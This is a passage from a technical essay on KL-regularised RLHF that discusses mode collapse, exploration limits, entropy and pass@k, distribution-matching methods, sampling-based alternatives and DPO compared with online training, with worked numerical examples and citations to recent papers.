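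With exact gradients, this setback would be temporary, because the three pushes are all zero only at the target as long as every response keeps some probability. But if the gradients are estimated from samples, recovery depends on drawing the good response while training is making it rarer.

Suppose the policy ends up always answering A. Its average reward has risen from 0.991 to 1, so the reward curve looks like progress. The KL penalty is log(1/0.99), or 0.01, so the objective is 0.99, while the best possible value is 1.59. The shortfall of 0.60 equals the policy's reverse KL to the target, which is log(1/0.549) because the target gives A a probability of 0.549.

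### A convex objective that is still hard to optimise

The objective itself doesn't trap the policy at A. Reverse KL is convex in the policy's probabilities, so it keeps falling as the policy moves in a straight line from any distribution to the target. Replacing 1% of the stuck policy's responses with draws from the target would lower the divergence from 0.600 to 0.572.

Training can't take that route, because it changes a network's weights using samples. The push on a response also shrinks with its probability. Suppose the policy has cut the good response to a thousandth of its reference probability. The KL penalty then adds 6.9 to the response's penalised reward, but the policy writes that response only once in ten million attempts, so the push on its logit is about 0.0000016, compared with 0.0009 at the start.

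The shortfall is also hard to measure, because it depends on log Z. In the tree, a set of 1,000 samples from the reference model would have about a 90% chance of missing the good response. The estimate of log Z would then typically be 0.994, and the stuck policy would seem to be 0.004 below the optimum instead of 0.600.

According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), as this happens the reward improves, the KL divergence stabilises and each output scores well on its own. The problem appears only in properties of the whole distribution, such as diversity and task coverage, which standard RLHF training loops seldom measure.

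### When the target itself is narrow

For any two responses a and b, Z cancels in the ratio of their target probabilities:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)]·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the reference ratio by about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that the loss of diversity often results from the objective itself. The paper describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10^43.

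*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives a positive probability to every response that has one under the reference model. This is true of the optimum, but a response with a positive probability as small as 10^−43 will never be sampled in practice.

The target in the A/B tree changes completely with β:

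| β | A | B, good ending | B, bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.449 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | Below 0.000001 |

A policy that nearly always answers A is close to the target at β = 2. At β = 0.5, the same policy is a serious training failure, 4.4 below the optimum. The correct policy at that β is just as narrow but gives the good response. So we can't tell from low diversity alone which of the two causes is responsible.

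Two responses are equally probable under the target when β equals their reward difference divided by the difference of their reference log-probabilities. In the tree this happens at β = 0.98. GX-Chen and colleagues work through a case with two peaks, one with reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, the other with reward 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the more probable peak should change at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132, and the trained policies switched peaks between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

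When two responses earn the same reward, β has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities in the target. If a model's usual proof is 15 times as probable as an unusual one and a checker gives both a reward of 1, lowering β makes wrong answers less probable, but the usual proof remains 15 times as probable as the unusual one.

### Does the direction of the KL matter?

Many researchers blame narrow policies on reverse KL because it is "mode-seeking". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes current methods' susceptibility to mode collapse to their shared use of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition holds only for models too simple to represent the target. When they fitted a single bell curve to a two-peaked target, reverse KL settled on one peak while forward KL spread over both. When they used a distribution with a separately adjustable probability for each outcome,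 minimising either KL recovered both peaks.

Large language models are more like the flexible case, although nobody has shown that they can represent the RLHF target exactly. If they can't, the reverse KL could still favour one peak, as it did in the three-response example at the start.

There is also a confusion between two KL divergences. One measures the distance from the policy to the reference model, and developers choose its direction when they choose the penalty. The other measures the distance from the policy to the target. Reversing the penalty changes the target and doesn't turn training into a forward-KL fit. With a penalty of β·KL(π_ref‖π), the optimum becomes

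π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. This holds if the highest reward is available among responses that the reference model can write. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of this objective isn't in general a forward-KL gradient towards any fixed target. A real forward-KL fit to π* would be supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, which nobody has.

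The optimum under the forward penalty can also be narrow. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best strategy gets at least 1 − ε of the output once its reward advantage divided by β reaches (1 − s)/ε, where s is its share under the reference model. But this optimum narrows much more slowly than the reverse-penalty optimum as that ratio grows. For example, if the reference model uses two strategies equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.1, the worse strategy gets 0.005% of the output under the reverse penalty and 4.7% under the forward penalty.

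The direction of the penalty therefore matters more than "designed to mode collapse" suggests, though the extra variety here comes from worse responses. The forward penalty also keeps the reference model's probability ratios between responses with equal rewards.

#### Collapse that the target doesn't explain

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. Most runs reached an average reward near 1. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run collapsed onto a single number across a range of β values and several random seeds. That number was usually 1, which the base model already produced more often.

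This experiment supports their conclusion less directly than it seems to. The rewards for 1 and 2 are equal, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between them. That target favours 1, so runs that settled on 2 can't have been approaching it. Even in the runs that settled on 1, a complete collapse goes beyond the target unless the base model hardly ever wrote 2. Some of the narrowing must therefore have come from training.

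The logit formula shows how this can happen without sampling noise. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no penalty, the push on a correct answer's logit is its probability times 1 − P, where P is the total probability of all correct answers. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, their pushes are 0.06 and 0.03, so the ratio of the first probability to the second grows even though both answers are correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that, in an idealised model of this kind, the correct answer that starts out most probable eventually ends up with all the probability. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards its reference value, but only weakly when β is small.

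*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise calls insufficient exploration an incomplete explanation and attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward. The experiment with 1 and 2 seems to involve this mechanism more than a narrow target.

#### Changing the target

The remedy proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good responses have equal probability under the target. In each batch it finds the responses whose reward is above a threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, called the anchor z. Every other response y above the threshold then gets the reward

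r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The added term cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor. If the anchor is 15 times as probable as another correct answer and β is 0.1, the rarer answer gets a reward of 1.27 instead of 1. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers almost equally often, and the format stayed correct.

A second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended questions, with one reward model scoring its answers during training and a different one scoring the final answers. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, two policy-gradient methods that score each response relative to others for the same prompt.

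| Method | Score from the second reward model | Functionally distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved quality, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward version is clearly different. Semantic diversity stayed below the base model's with every method. In a drug-design task, MARA raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4%, from 6,569 to 6,834.

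MARA also does not solve the search problem, because it can raise the reward of a rare response only after the policy has sampled it. It weakens the reference model's influence on responses that have high reward but low probability under the reference model. Over-optimised responses have both properties, so MARA would probably be riskier with a reward model that makes mistakes.

### What exploration theory guarantees

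RLHF normally relies on passive exploration, in which the randomness of the current policy is the only source of variety. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail badly. They study online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, has a labeller compare them, and refits the policy to all comparisons so far. Even with one prompt and only two possible responses, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for

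½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

The result applies when β is below about 0.087. At β = 0.05 the guaranteed delay is 6 rounds, but at 0.01 it is 134,000 and at 0.005 it is 36 billion. As in the A/B tree, the delay occurs because the reference model rarely gives the best response. Online DPO fails here even though it samples from its own policy, as Xie and colleagues stress, so training on the learner's own states isn't enough.

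Their alternative, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference model. The new term lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, which leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. This follows an old principle called optimism, which is to act as if uncertain options were as good as the data allow. The policy then either earns a high reward or gets data that corrects the guess. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes such bonuses as overestimates of uncertain rewards that lead the policy to try uncertain responses.

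The number of rounds that XPO needs depends on how well the best possible data distribution could cover all the policies under consideration, not on how well the reference model covers them, and it doesn't grow exponentially with 1/β. But the bound on the number of rounds also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 5, that factor is e^20, or about 485 million. In a preliminary experiment, XPO needed significantly less preference data to match the performance of other DPO variants.

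Later work disputes how much such bonuses achieve. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that the theory behind XPO and two similar methods doesn't produce real optimism. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the way optimistic methods choose responses to compare can make exploration inefficient. Its algorithm instead chooses comparisons to reduce uncertainty about the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy.

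#### The cost of finding what the model rarely writes

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of responses that need a reward label from the number the computer has to generate. They measure the difficulty with the coverage coefficient, the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all prompts and responses. This is roughly the number of draws from the reference model needed to see a high reward by chance. In the A/B tree at β = 1, it is 0.449/0.0001, or about 4,490.

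Clever exploration can avoid this burden in labels but not in computation. Foster and colleagues prove that, in their framework, the number of generated responses must be at least on the order of the coverage coefficient or exp(R_max/β), whichever is smaller, where R_max is the highest possible reward. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few labels and computation polynomial in the coverage coefficient. It uses extra computation during sampling to search through the reference model's responses. They also prove that changing only the training loss, as XPO does, can't give the same guarantee in polynomial time.

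Exploring one token at a time can take less computation than exploring whole responses. In the tree, the target is 45 times as likely as the reference model to begin with B, and then about 100 times as likely to choose the good ending. The coefficient for the whole response is the product of these numbers, about 4,500, while the largest coefficient for a single token is about 100. If a response had ten such rare choices, the product would be enormous, but the largest single factor would stay the same. Foster and colleagues show that the computation needed can depend on token-level coverage, under additional assumptions about how the soft value depends on known features of the text.

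All these proofs apply to simple policies whose probabilities are determined by a fixed set of features. A language model could fit this description if only its last layer were trained, but ordinary training changes the features too.

### Entropy and pass@k

Most recent measurements of narrowing come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. Researchers usually report either the policy's entropy (its average uncertainty about the next token) or pass@k (the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts).

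Entropy often falls quickly during training. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports that one search agent's entropy dropped from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. It describes a loop in which training reinforces successful responses, the policy concentrates on them, and there is less variety left to learn from. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the decline comes mainly from tokens with positive advantages, which training makes more probable. The decline also depends on how varied the training data is, how far the algorithm limits each update, and whether it reuses responses from an earlier version of the policy.

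*Escape the Language Prior* (2026) reports an extreme case in a model that answers questions about audio. Under GRPO, its average reasoning text shrank from 62.6 words to 1.75 over 996 steps, while the reward rose to 0.83. The reward checked mainly the final answer and its format, and the model already tended to give brief answers, so reasoning this short may be close to optimal under the objective.

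Too much entropy can also hurt training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a failure in which the policy becomes so random that noise obscures the learning signal. In its experiments, a common remedy for falling entropy, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster, prevented entropy from collapsing, but performance still stalled later.

Pass@k can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Its average accuracy rises from 26% to 50%, but its pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%, because before training it could usually solve the second problem within 100 attempts.

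The target can't cause such a fall in pass@k. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the target's success rate on every problem is at least as high as the reference model's, so its pass@k is also at least as high for every k. If pass@k falls on the training problems, the trained model doesn't match the target. On new problems, the cause could also be poor generalisation.

Findings differ on whether a KL penalty prevents this narrowing. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that pass@k fell with or without a reverse-KL penalty, and recommends a forward-KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity fell continuously without a penalty and that a penalty preserved some of it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits the penalty because its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful. *SAGE*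 (2026) reviews work in which researchers weakened, removed or replaced the penalty.

| Work | With a reverse-KL penalty | Without a penalty | With a forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Choice of Divergence* | Pass@k falls, one style of solution | Pass@k falls | Several styles of solution |
| *Benefits and Pitfalls* | Keeps some diversity if the base model is capable, lowers training accuracy | Diversity keeps falling | Not reported |
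| *Rethinking Entropy Interventions* | Often negligible or harmful | Preferred | Not reported |
| *SAGE*, on earlier work | Narrows existing ways of reasoning | Can raise pass@k, may harm pass@1 or stability | Can raise pass@k, may harm pass@1 or stability |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Collapse in the 1-or-2 task | Not reported | Less diverse than MARA in the 1-or-2 task |

These works use different tasks, base models and penalty strengths, so they don't all contradict each other. *Benefits and Pitfalls* suggests that the quality of the base model explains much of the disagreement. Staying close to a good base model preserves useful variety, but with a weak one the penalty mostly holds learning back. The clearest conflict is over forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence* presents it as the solution, while GX-Chen and colleagues found it insufficient without a change to the rewards. The slower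 narrowing under a forward penalty could explain both results, since it may be enough for one task but not for another.

### When a strong reference model is enough

Some theoretical results suggest that exploration is a mild problem given a good reference model and a KL penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with an optimistic algorithm, the regret (the total shortfall over T rounds) grows only with the logarithm of T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) obtains logarithmic regret without optimism, by always sampling from the policy that looks best on the data so far. This works because the KL penalty keeps every possible target within a bounded ratio of the reference model.

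How mild it is depends on that bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target can't make a response more than exp(1/β) times as probable as the reference model does. At β = 1 that factor is 2.7, so any response that is common under the target is also fairly common under the reference model. At β = 0.1 the factor is 22,000, and at 0.01 it is about 10^43. A regret that grows slowly with T can still be enormous if its constant depends on such a factor. The logarithmic guarantees are therefore compatible with the exponential delay that Xie and colleagues prove for small β.

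For a problem with a checkable answer, the reference model's success rate is a practical guide to how hard exploration will be. When β is small, the coverage coefficient is about one divided by that rate. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts include a correct answer about 15% of the time, so training will soon have one to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, training may never produce a correct answer. But at β = 0.1 the target would solve that problem only 2% of the time, so a policy can come close to the target without finding the answer. An answer so unlikely under the reference model adds little to the objective.

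The form of the reward also matters. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the reference model makes a good choice at each token half the time, independently of the others. A fully good response then has a probability of about 10^−30. If the reward counts good tokens, the policy can learn from every batch which choices help and improve step by step. If the reward is zero until all 100 tokens are right, sampling will in practice never find the answer, even though the coverage coefficient can be the same in both cases.

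RLHF often looks more like the first case. The Pythia 2.8B summarisation run described earlier made its responses, by geometric average, nearly 70 billion times as probable as they were under the reference model. It didn't need to sample 70 billion summaries to do this, because a somewhat better summary earns a somewhat higher reward and each update builds on the last. Finding a better response is hard when the early steps towards it earn no more than the alternatives, as with B in the tree.

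*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a KL penalty towards a reference model can make online learning slow, unstable and suboptimal for commonly used types of policy, even when the reference model was trained on expert demonstrations.

If the reference model almost never reaches the right answer, training can use one written in the dataset. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before answering questions with written answers in the dataset. They compared three rewards: the exact-match reward of ordinary reinforcement learning, the probability of the written answer, and its log-probability. On long answers, such as mathematical proofs, exact matches almost never happened and the probabilities were close to zero,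 so models trained with either of those rewards learned nothing useful. The log-probability reward did about as well as supervised fine-tuning. Its gradient includes a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the written answer, even if the model would never have produced it.

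## Can the same target be reached without reinforcement learning?

The formula for the target policy depends on a reference model, a reward and β, but not on a training algorithm. If other methods can reach the same target, reinforcement learning is only one way to solve the RLHF problem, and the difficulty with exploration may come from the algorithm rather than the target. Some alternatives still have to find good responses by sampling from a model, while others learn from a fixed set of comparisons without searching.

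### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward gives only the top-scoring response, or chooses among responses tied for the top score. They call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly.

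In their alternative, the reference model is a prior belief, exp(r/β) is evidence, and the target policy is the posterior. Shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero leaves the target unchanged and lets us treat exp(r(y)/β) as the probability that a reader approves response y. The target is then the distribution of the reference model's approved responses. In the earlier example with three equally likely responses, the shifted rewards are 0, −1 and −2. At β = 1, the reader always approves A, approves B 37% of the time and approves C 14% of the time. The overall approval rate is 0.501, so A's share of the approved responses is 0.333/0.501 = 0.665, which is the target's probability for A.

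The RLHF objective is then a lower bound on the log of the approval rate. Multiplying and dividing by π(y) inside the sum gives

log P(approval) = log Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) = log E_π[π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/π(y)]

≥ E_π[r(y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref),

because the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. The last line is the RLHF objective divided by β. Variational inference raises a bound of this kind by adjusting π, and by the identity derived earlier the remaining gap is KL(π‖π*).

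Korbak, Perez and Buckley see a practical advantage in separating the choice of a target from the method that approximates it. A model can misbehave because its developers chose a bad target or because training didn't get close to a good one.

They argue against the reinforcement learning framework by pointing to a "double dissociation": reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, and minimising a divergence works well without reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that "reinforcement learning" is just another way to describe this matching for one choice of reward.

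The first half of this argument is weaker in practice than in theory, because it concerns the optimum. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy, and a team can stop training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but notes, in line with Gao and colleagues' results, that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping early. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also concede that their account doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and that it gives little guidance on training settings.

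#### Is a spread of answers worth having?

Other researchers disputed the argument in online discussion. One objection was that a model should usually give the output that looks best, and that choice isn't random. If a user wants ten different attempts at a problem, developers can reward solutions that would work if the previous ones failed. On this view, staying close to web text seems a roundabout way to get variety, and the KL penalty is an optimisation aid that keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model stays accurate. Another objection was that a model that uses tools or holds conversations needs to make good decisions, which is different from reproducing a distribution of texts.

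Korbak replied that human text contains knowledge, reasoning and values that may be worth keeping for their own sake. If the text is already roughly what people want, training only has to adjust it, and the reward model only has to be right about similar text. A Bayesian also shouldn't trust the reward model blindly. Korbak largely agreed that a model that acts in the world should have one best action per state. The paper adds that a full distribution is useful even for translation or summarisation, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor.

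Much of this disagreement depends on how good the reward is. If it captures everything people care about, including variety where they want it, there is little reason to preserve the reference model's habits, and β can go towards zero. If the reward model makes mistakes, the reference model contains information the reward lacks. The algebra is the same under both positions, and neither settles how to reach the target for a given β.

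### Distributional policy gradients

Distributional policy gradients (DPG) train a language model to minimise the forward KL to the target. Forward KL averages over the target's responses, which nobody can sample cheaply, so DPG samples from the learner and reweights:

−∇KL(π*‖π_θ) = Σ π*(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = E_πθ[(π*(y)/π_θ(y))·∇log π_θ(y)].

The formula looks like a policy gradient with the reward π*(y)/π_θ(y). Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, explain why it isn't reward maximisation. This "reward" depends on the policy, so the gradient of its average has a second term, which DPG leaves out. The average under the learner is 1 for every policy that can produce all of the target's responses, so there is nothing to maximise. In RLHF, as shown earlier, the corresponding term is zero.

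With exact gradients, DPG would avoid the slow start in the A/B tree. If each response has its own logit, the forward-KL push on that logit is π*(y) − π_θ(y). At the start, this difference is 0.449 for the rare good response, about 500 times the push from the RLHF gradient.

Sampling removes most of this advantage. The good response has a weight of about 4,500 but appears once in 10,000 samples, so nearly every batch misses it, and the few that contain it produce very large updates. The weights also depend on Z. If Z were estimated from samples without the good response, A would get a weight of 1.006, and the learner would seem to have reached the target already. DPG therefore still has to find rare good responses. Korbak and colleagues show that its gradients have the same high variance as those of reinforcement learning, and that subtracting a constant from the weights, a standard remedy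 in reinforcement learning, makes training more stable and efficient.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) extend DPG to a family of divergences in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. They test both directions of KL, total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) and Jensen-Shannon divergence (which compares each distribution with the average of the two). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also recasts the policy gradient as minimising divergence from the same kind of target, in both directions.

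Go and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In one experiment, the reward was the log-probability from a sentiment classifier and β was 0.1, so the reverse-KL version was ordinary RL with a KL penalty. It had by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest sentiment score, but it did poorly on the other three divergences and its texts were less varied. The other versions reduced all four divergences, and the Jensen-Shannon version did best overall.

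Another test, run with four different words, rewarded texts for containing the chosen word. The most common, "amazing", appeared in about one in 1,000 texts from the original model, while "Wikileaks" appeared in about one in 125,000. Averaged over the four words, every version moved towards the target. The forward-KL version did worst, even when Go and colleagues measured success by forward KL, probably because its weights varied so much. Larger batches reduced the variance, but the forward-KL version still did worse than the others.

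They also tried targets that the learner could represent exactly. Under reverse KL, the policy's entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered as the policy covered the rest of the target. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that reverse KL doesn't have to end in a narrow policy when the model is flexible enough, though the policy can be narrow for part of training.

Distribution matching does seem to have an advantage when people care about the whole set of outputs, for example when they want half of a model's biographies to contain more female than male pronouns. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward computed on one text at a time can't encode such a requirement. DPG meets it with a target of the form π_ref(y)·exp(λ·φ(y)), where φ(y) records a feature of the text and λ is a coefficient found in advance. Once λ is fixed, however, λ·φ is an ordinary reward, so Go and colleagues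 were also able to approach this target by reverse KL. That version gave the best results on the gender task, apparently with some loss of diversity.

### Sampling from the target without training

In principle, rejection sampling can reach the same target without any training, using only a fixed language model, a scorer and a random number generator. It draws a response y from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Otherwise, it discards the response and draws another. The accepted responses follow the target policy exactly.

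The drawback is the number of attempts needed for each new answer. About half of attempts succeed in the three-response example, but only one in 4,500 does in the A/B tree, where r_max is 10. RL does its search during training, after which each answer takes one attempt.

#### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling limits computation by fixing the number of attempts in advance. Its output distribution doesn't quite match the target, because it uses only the order of the rewards. With n = 3, it returns the three responses with probabilities (0.704, 0.259, 0.037), which is close to the target at β = 1. Doubling every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged but move the target to (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). A variant that picks among the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β) does approach the target as n grows.

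Both versions can return only responses that the reference model has generated. In the tree, it would take about 6,900 attempts to have a 50% chance of seeing the good response.

#### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects among responses while they are still incomplete. It generates several in parallel, estimates the soft value of each at chosen points, and gives more weight to those whose soft value has risen. It then draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, so promising beginnings tend to be copied and poor ones dropped. With exact soft values, the weighted responses converge to the target distribution as their number grows. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats the RLHF target as a special case of this method, and compares the functions that guide the selection to the critic in reinforcement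 learning, which estimates future reward.

Judging beginnings helps find rare good responses. Suppose 15 attempts start in the A/B tree and we know the soft values. At least one attempt begins with B about 14% of the time. A single B then has so much weight that about 13 of the 15 new attempts start from it, each with a 1% chance of producing the good response. The good response turns up in 1.7% of runs, about 11 times as often as with best-of-15.

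This calculation assumes the soft value of B is known, but that value has to be learned from complete responses, so some of the search happens before SMC starts. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (AMC) trains a separate network on runs from the fixed model to predict a run's ordinary future reward. This saves computation but, as the paper acknowledges, biases the estimates. In the tree, B has an ordinary value of 0.1 and A has 1, so this shortcut would discard B.

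The tasks in the experiments were less extreme. They covered online shopping, science exercises in a text world (SciWorld) and crafting recipes based on Minecraft. Each score in the table is the reward of the best attempt, averaged over three trials.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Best-of-15 | AMC with 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| Shopping | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
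| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| Crafting | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Best-of-15 accounts for most of the improvement in four of the five rows, and in the last row it beats AMC. The suggested reason is that GPT-5.1 already does well at crafting and its runs are similar, so the value network had little to learn from and AMC discarded some good attempts. On SciWorld, with the small model Qwen-2.5-3B, AMC needed 25 attempts to outperform published results for the same model trained with GRPO. These scores are for the best attempt, as chosen by the task's own reward, so they don't measure how closely a typical attempt follows the target.

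### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the search by going back to the labelled comparisons. As shown earlier, any policy is the target for the reward β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant for each prompt. DPO writes the reward in this form, with the language model in training as π, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss. The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, the loss is

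−log σ(β·log(π_θ(c)/π_ref(c)) − β·log(π_θ(d)/π_ref(d))).

Computing the loss requires only two language models and a fixed comparison. In the three-response example at β = 1, the target's log ratios to the reference model are 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309. The log ratios of neighbouring responses differ by 1, as their rewards do, so the formula predicts the labellers' preferences exactly. Given unlimited comparisons among the three responses, the loss is lowest at the RLHF target.

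DPO has the same target as RLHF, but the answers to three of the four questions from the start are different. DPO's data are fixed in advance, it trains on the prefixes in the dataset, and it doesn't learn by trial and error. The target therefore can't determine these three properties. The remaining question, whether there is a demonstrator, has the same answer for both methods because it depends on where the comparisons come from.

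DPO doesn't have to find rare good responses, but it also learns little about responses that the dataset leaves out. Suppose the reference model writes a fourth response, D, once in a million attempts, and no comparison includes it. If a policy keeps A, B and C in their correct proportions, its DPO loss is the same whether it writes D half the time or hardly ever. In RLHF, the KL penalty would allow so much D only if the reward model gave it a score of about 15, compared with 2 for A. The comparisons don't determine D's score either, but it would have to be very wrong for D to become common.

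### When the two routes have the same optimum

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why anyone should train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning when a single round of supervised learning on the same comparisons could give the same policy. They use "offline" for training directly on the fixed comparisons, as DPO does, and "online" for training on fresh samples that a reward model scores.

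They prove that the two have the same optimum under certain conditions. The main condition is that the reward models under consideration match the policies, so that every reward function is the total log-probability that some policy gives to a response. This is plausible because developers usually build a reward model from the same network as the policy, with a new last layer that returns a single score. The theorem also assumes exact optimisation, β = 1 and a language model that can represent the best solution. It holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover the possible responses badly.

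Fitting a reward model and running DPO minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same best function, r̂ = log(π_dpo/π_ref). The RLHF target for this reward is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂), which is π_dpo. The language model can represent that policy, so the reverse KL reaches zero there, and RLHF has the same optimal policy as DPO. If several functions fit equally well, as when D is missing from the data, the two methods share the same set of optima but may pick different ones.

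Swamy and colleagues describe RLHF as two projections, each of which finds the nearest member of a set. The first finds the reward model nearest to the preference data under forward KL, and the second finds the language model nearest to the reward model's target under reverse KL. Xiao and colleagues also use a forward KL followed by a reverse KL, but their forward KL fits a distribution over responses to the chosen responses. In Swamy and colleagues' version, the forward KL fits predicted preferences to the labellers' actual choices, which is ordinary reward-model training, so they don't need to treat the rejected responses as random noise.

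Another of their theorems concerns a version of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats a demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. When the loss is linear, the model's samples contribute zero to the average gradient, so the expected update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

### Online training won anyway

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained both the offline and online policies with DPO to keep the comparison fair. For the offline policy, they started from a supervised fine-tuned model and trained it on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online policy, they trained a reward model from the same starting model on the same comparisons. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model,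 and paired the top and bottom summaries as a new comparison. They ran DPO on these comparisons with unchanged settings.

GPT-4o judged the results, and each experiment used three random seeds. Online training consistently beat offline training, even when both policies had taken the same number of gradient steps. In runs that varied the amount of preference data, its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels. To check that online training wasn't just exploiting the judge, Swamy and colleagues also compared the policies on an objective that combines fit to the data with a KL penalty, and the online policy again did better.

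The online training here uses no PPO or other policy gradient method, and it samples only once, from the starting policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a reward model and fresh samples than for using any particular reinforcement learning algorithm.

It also changes the target, because the DPO policy becomes the new reference model when online training starts from it. If both rounds reached their targets with the same reward, the result would be proportional to π_ref·exp(2r/β), which weights reward more heavily than the original target. Ranking the pairs adds to the push towards high reward, because the higher-scoring summary always counts as the winner, even when the scores differ only slightly. Some of the gain might come from this stronger push, though more epochs of offline DPO didn't provide the same benefit.

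### Why might online training help?

Earlier work offered several explanations. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tang and colleagues ruled out other causes and concluded in 2024 that feedback on a policy's own samples is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism, since a reward model trained on the old data labels those samples.

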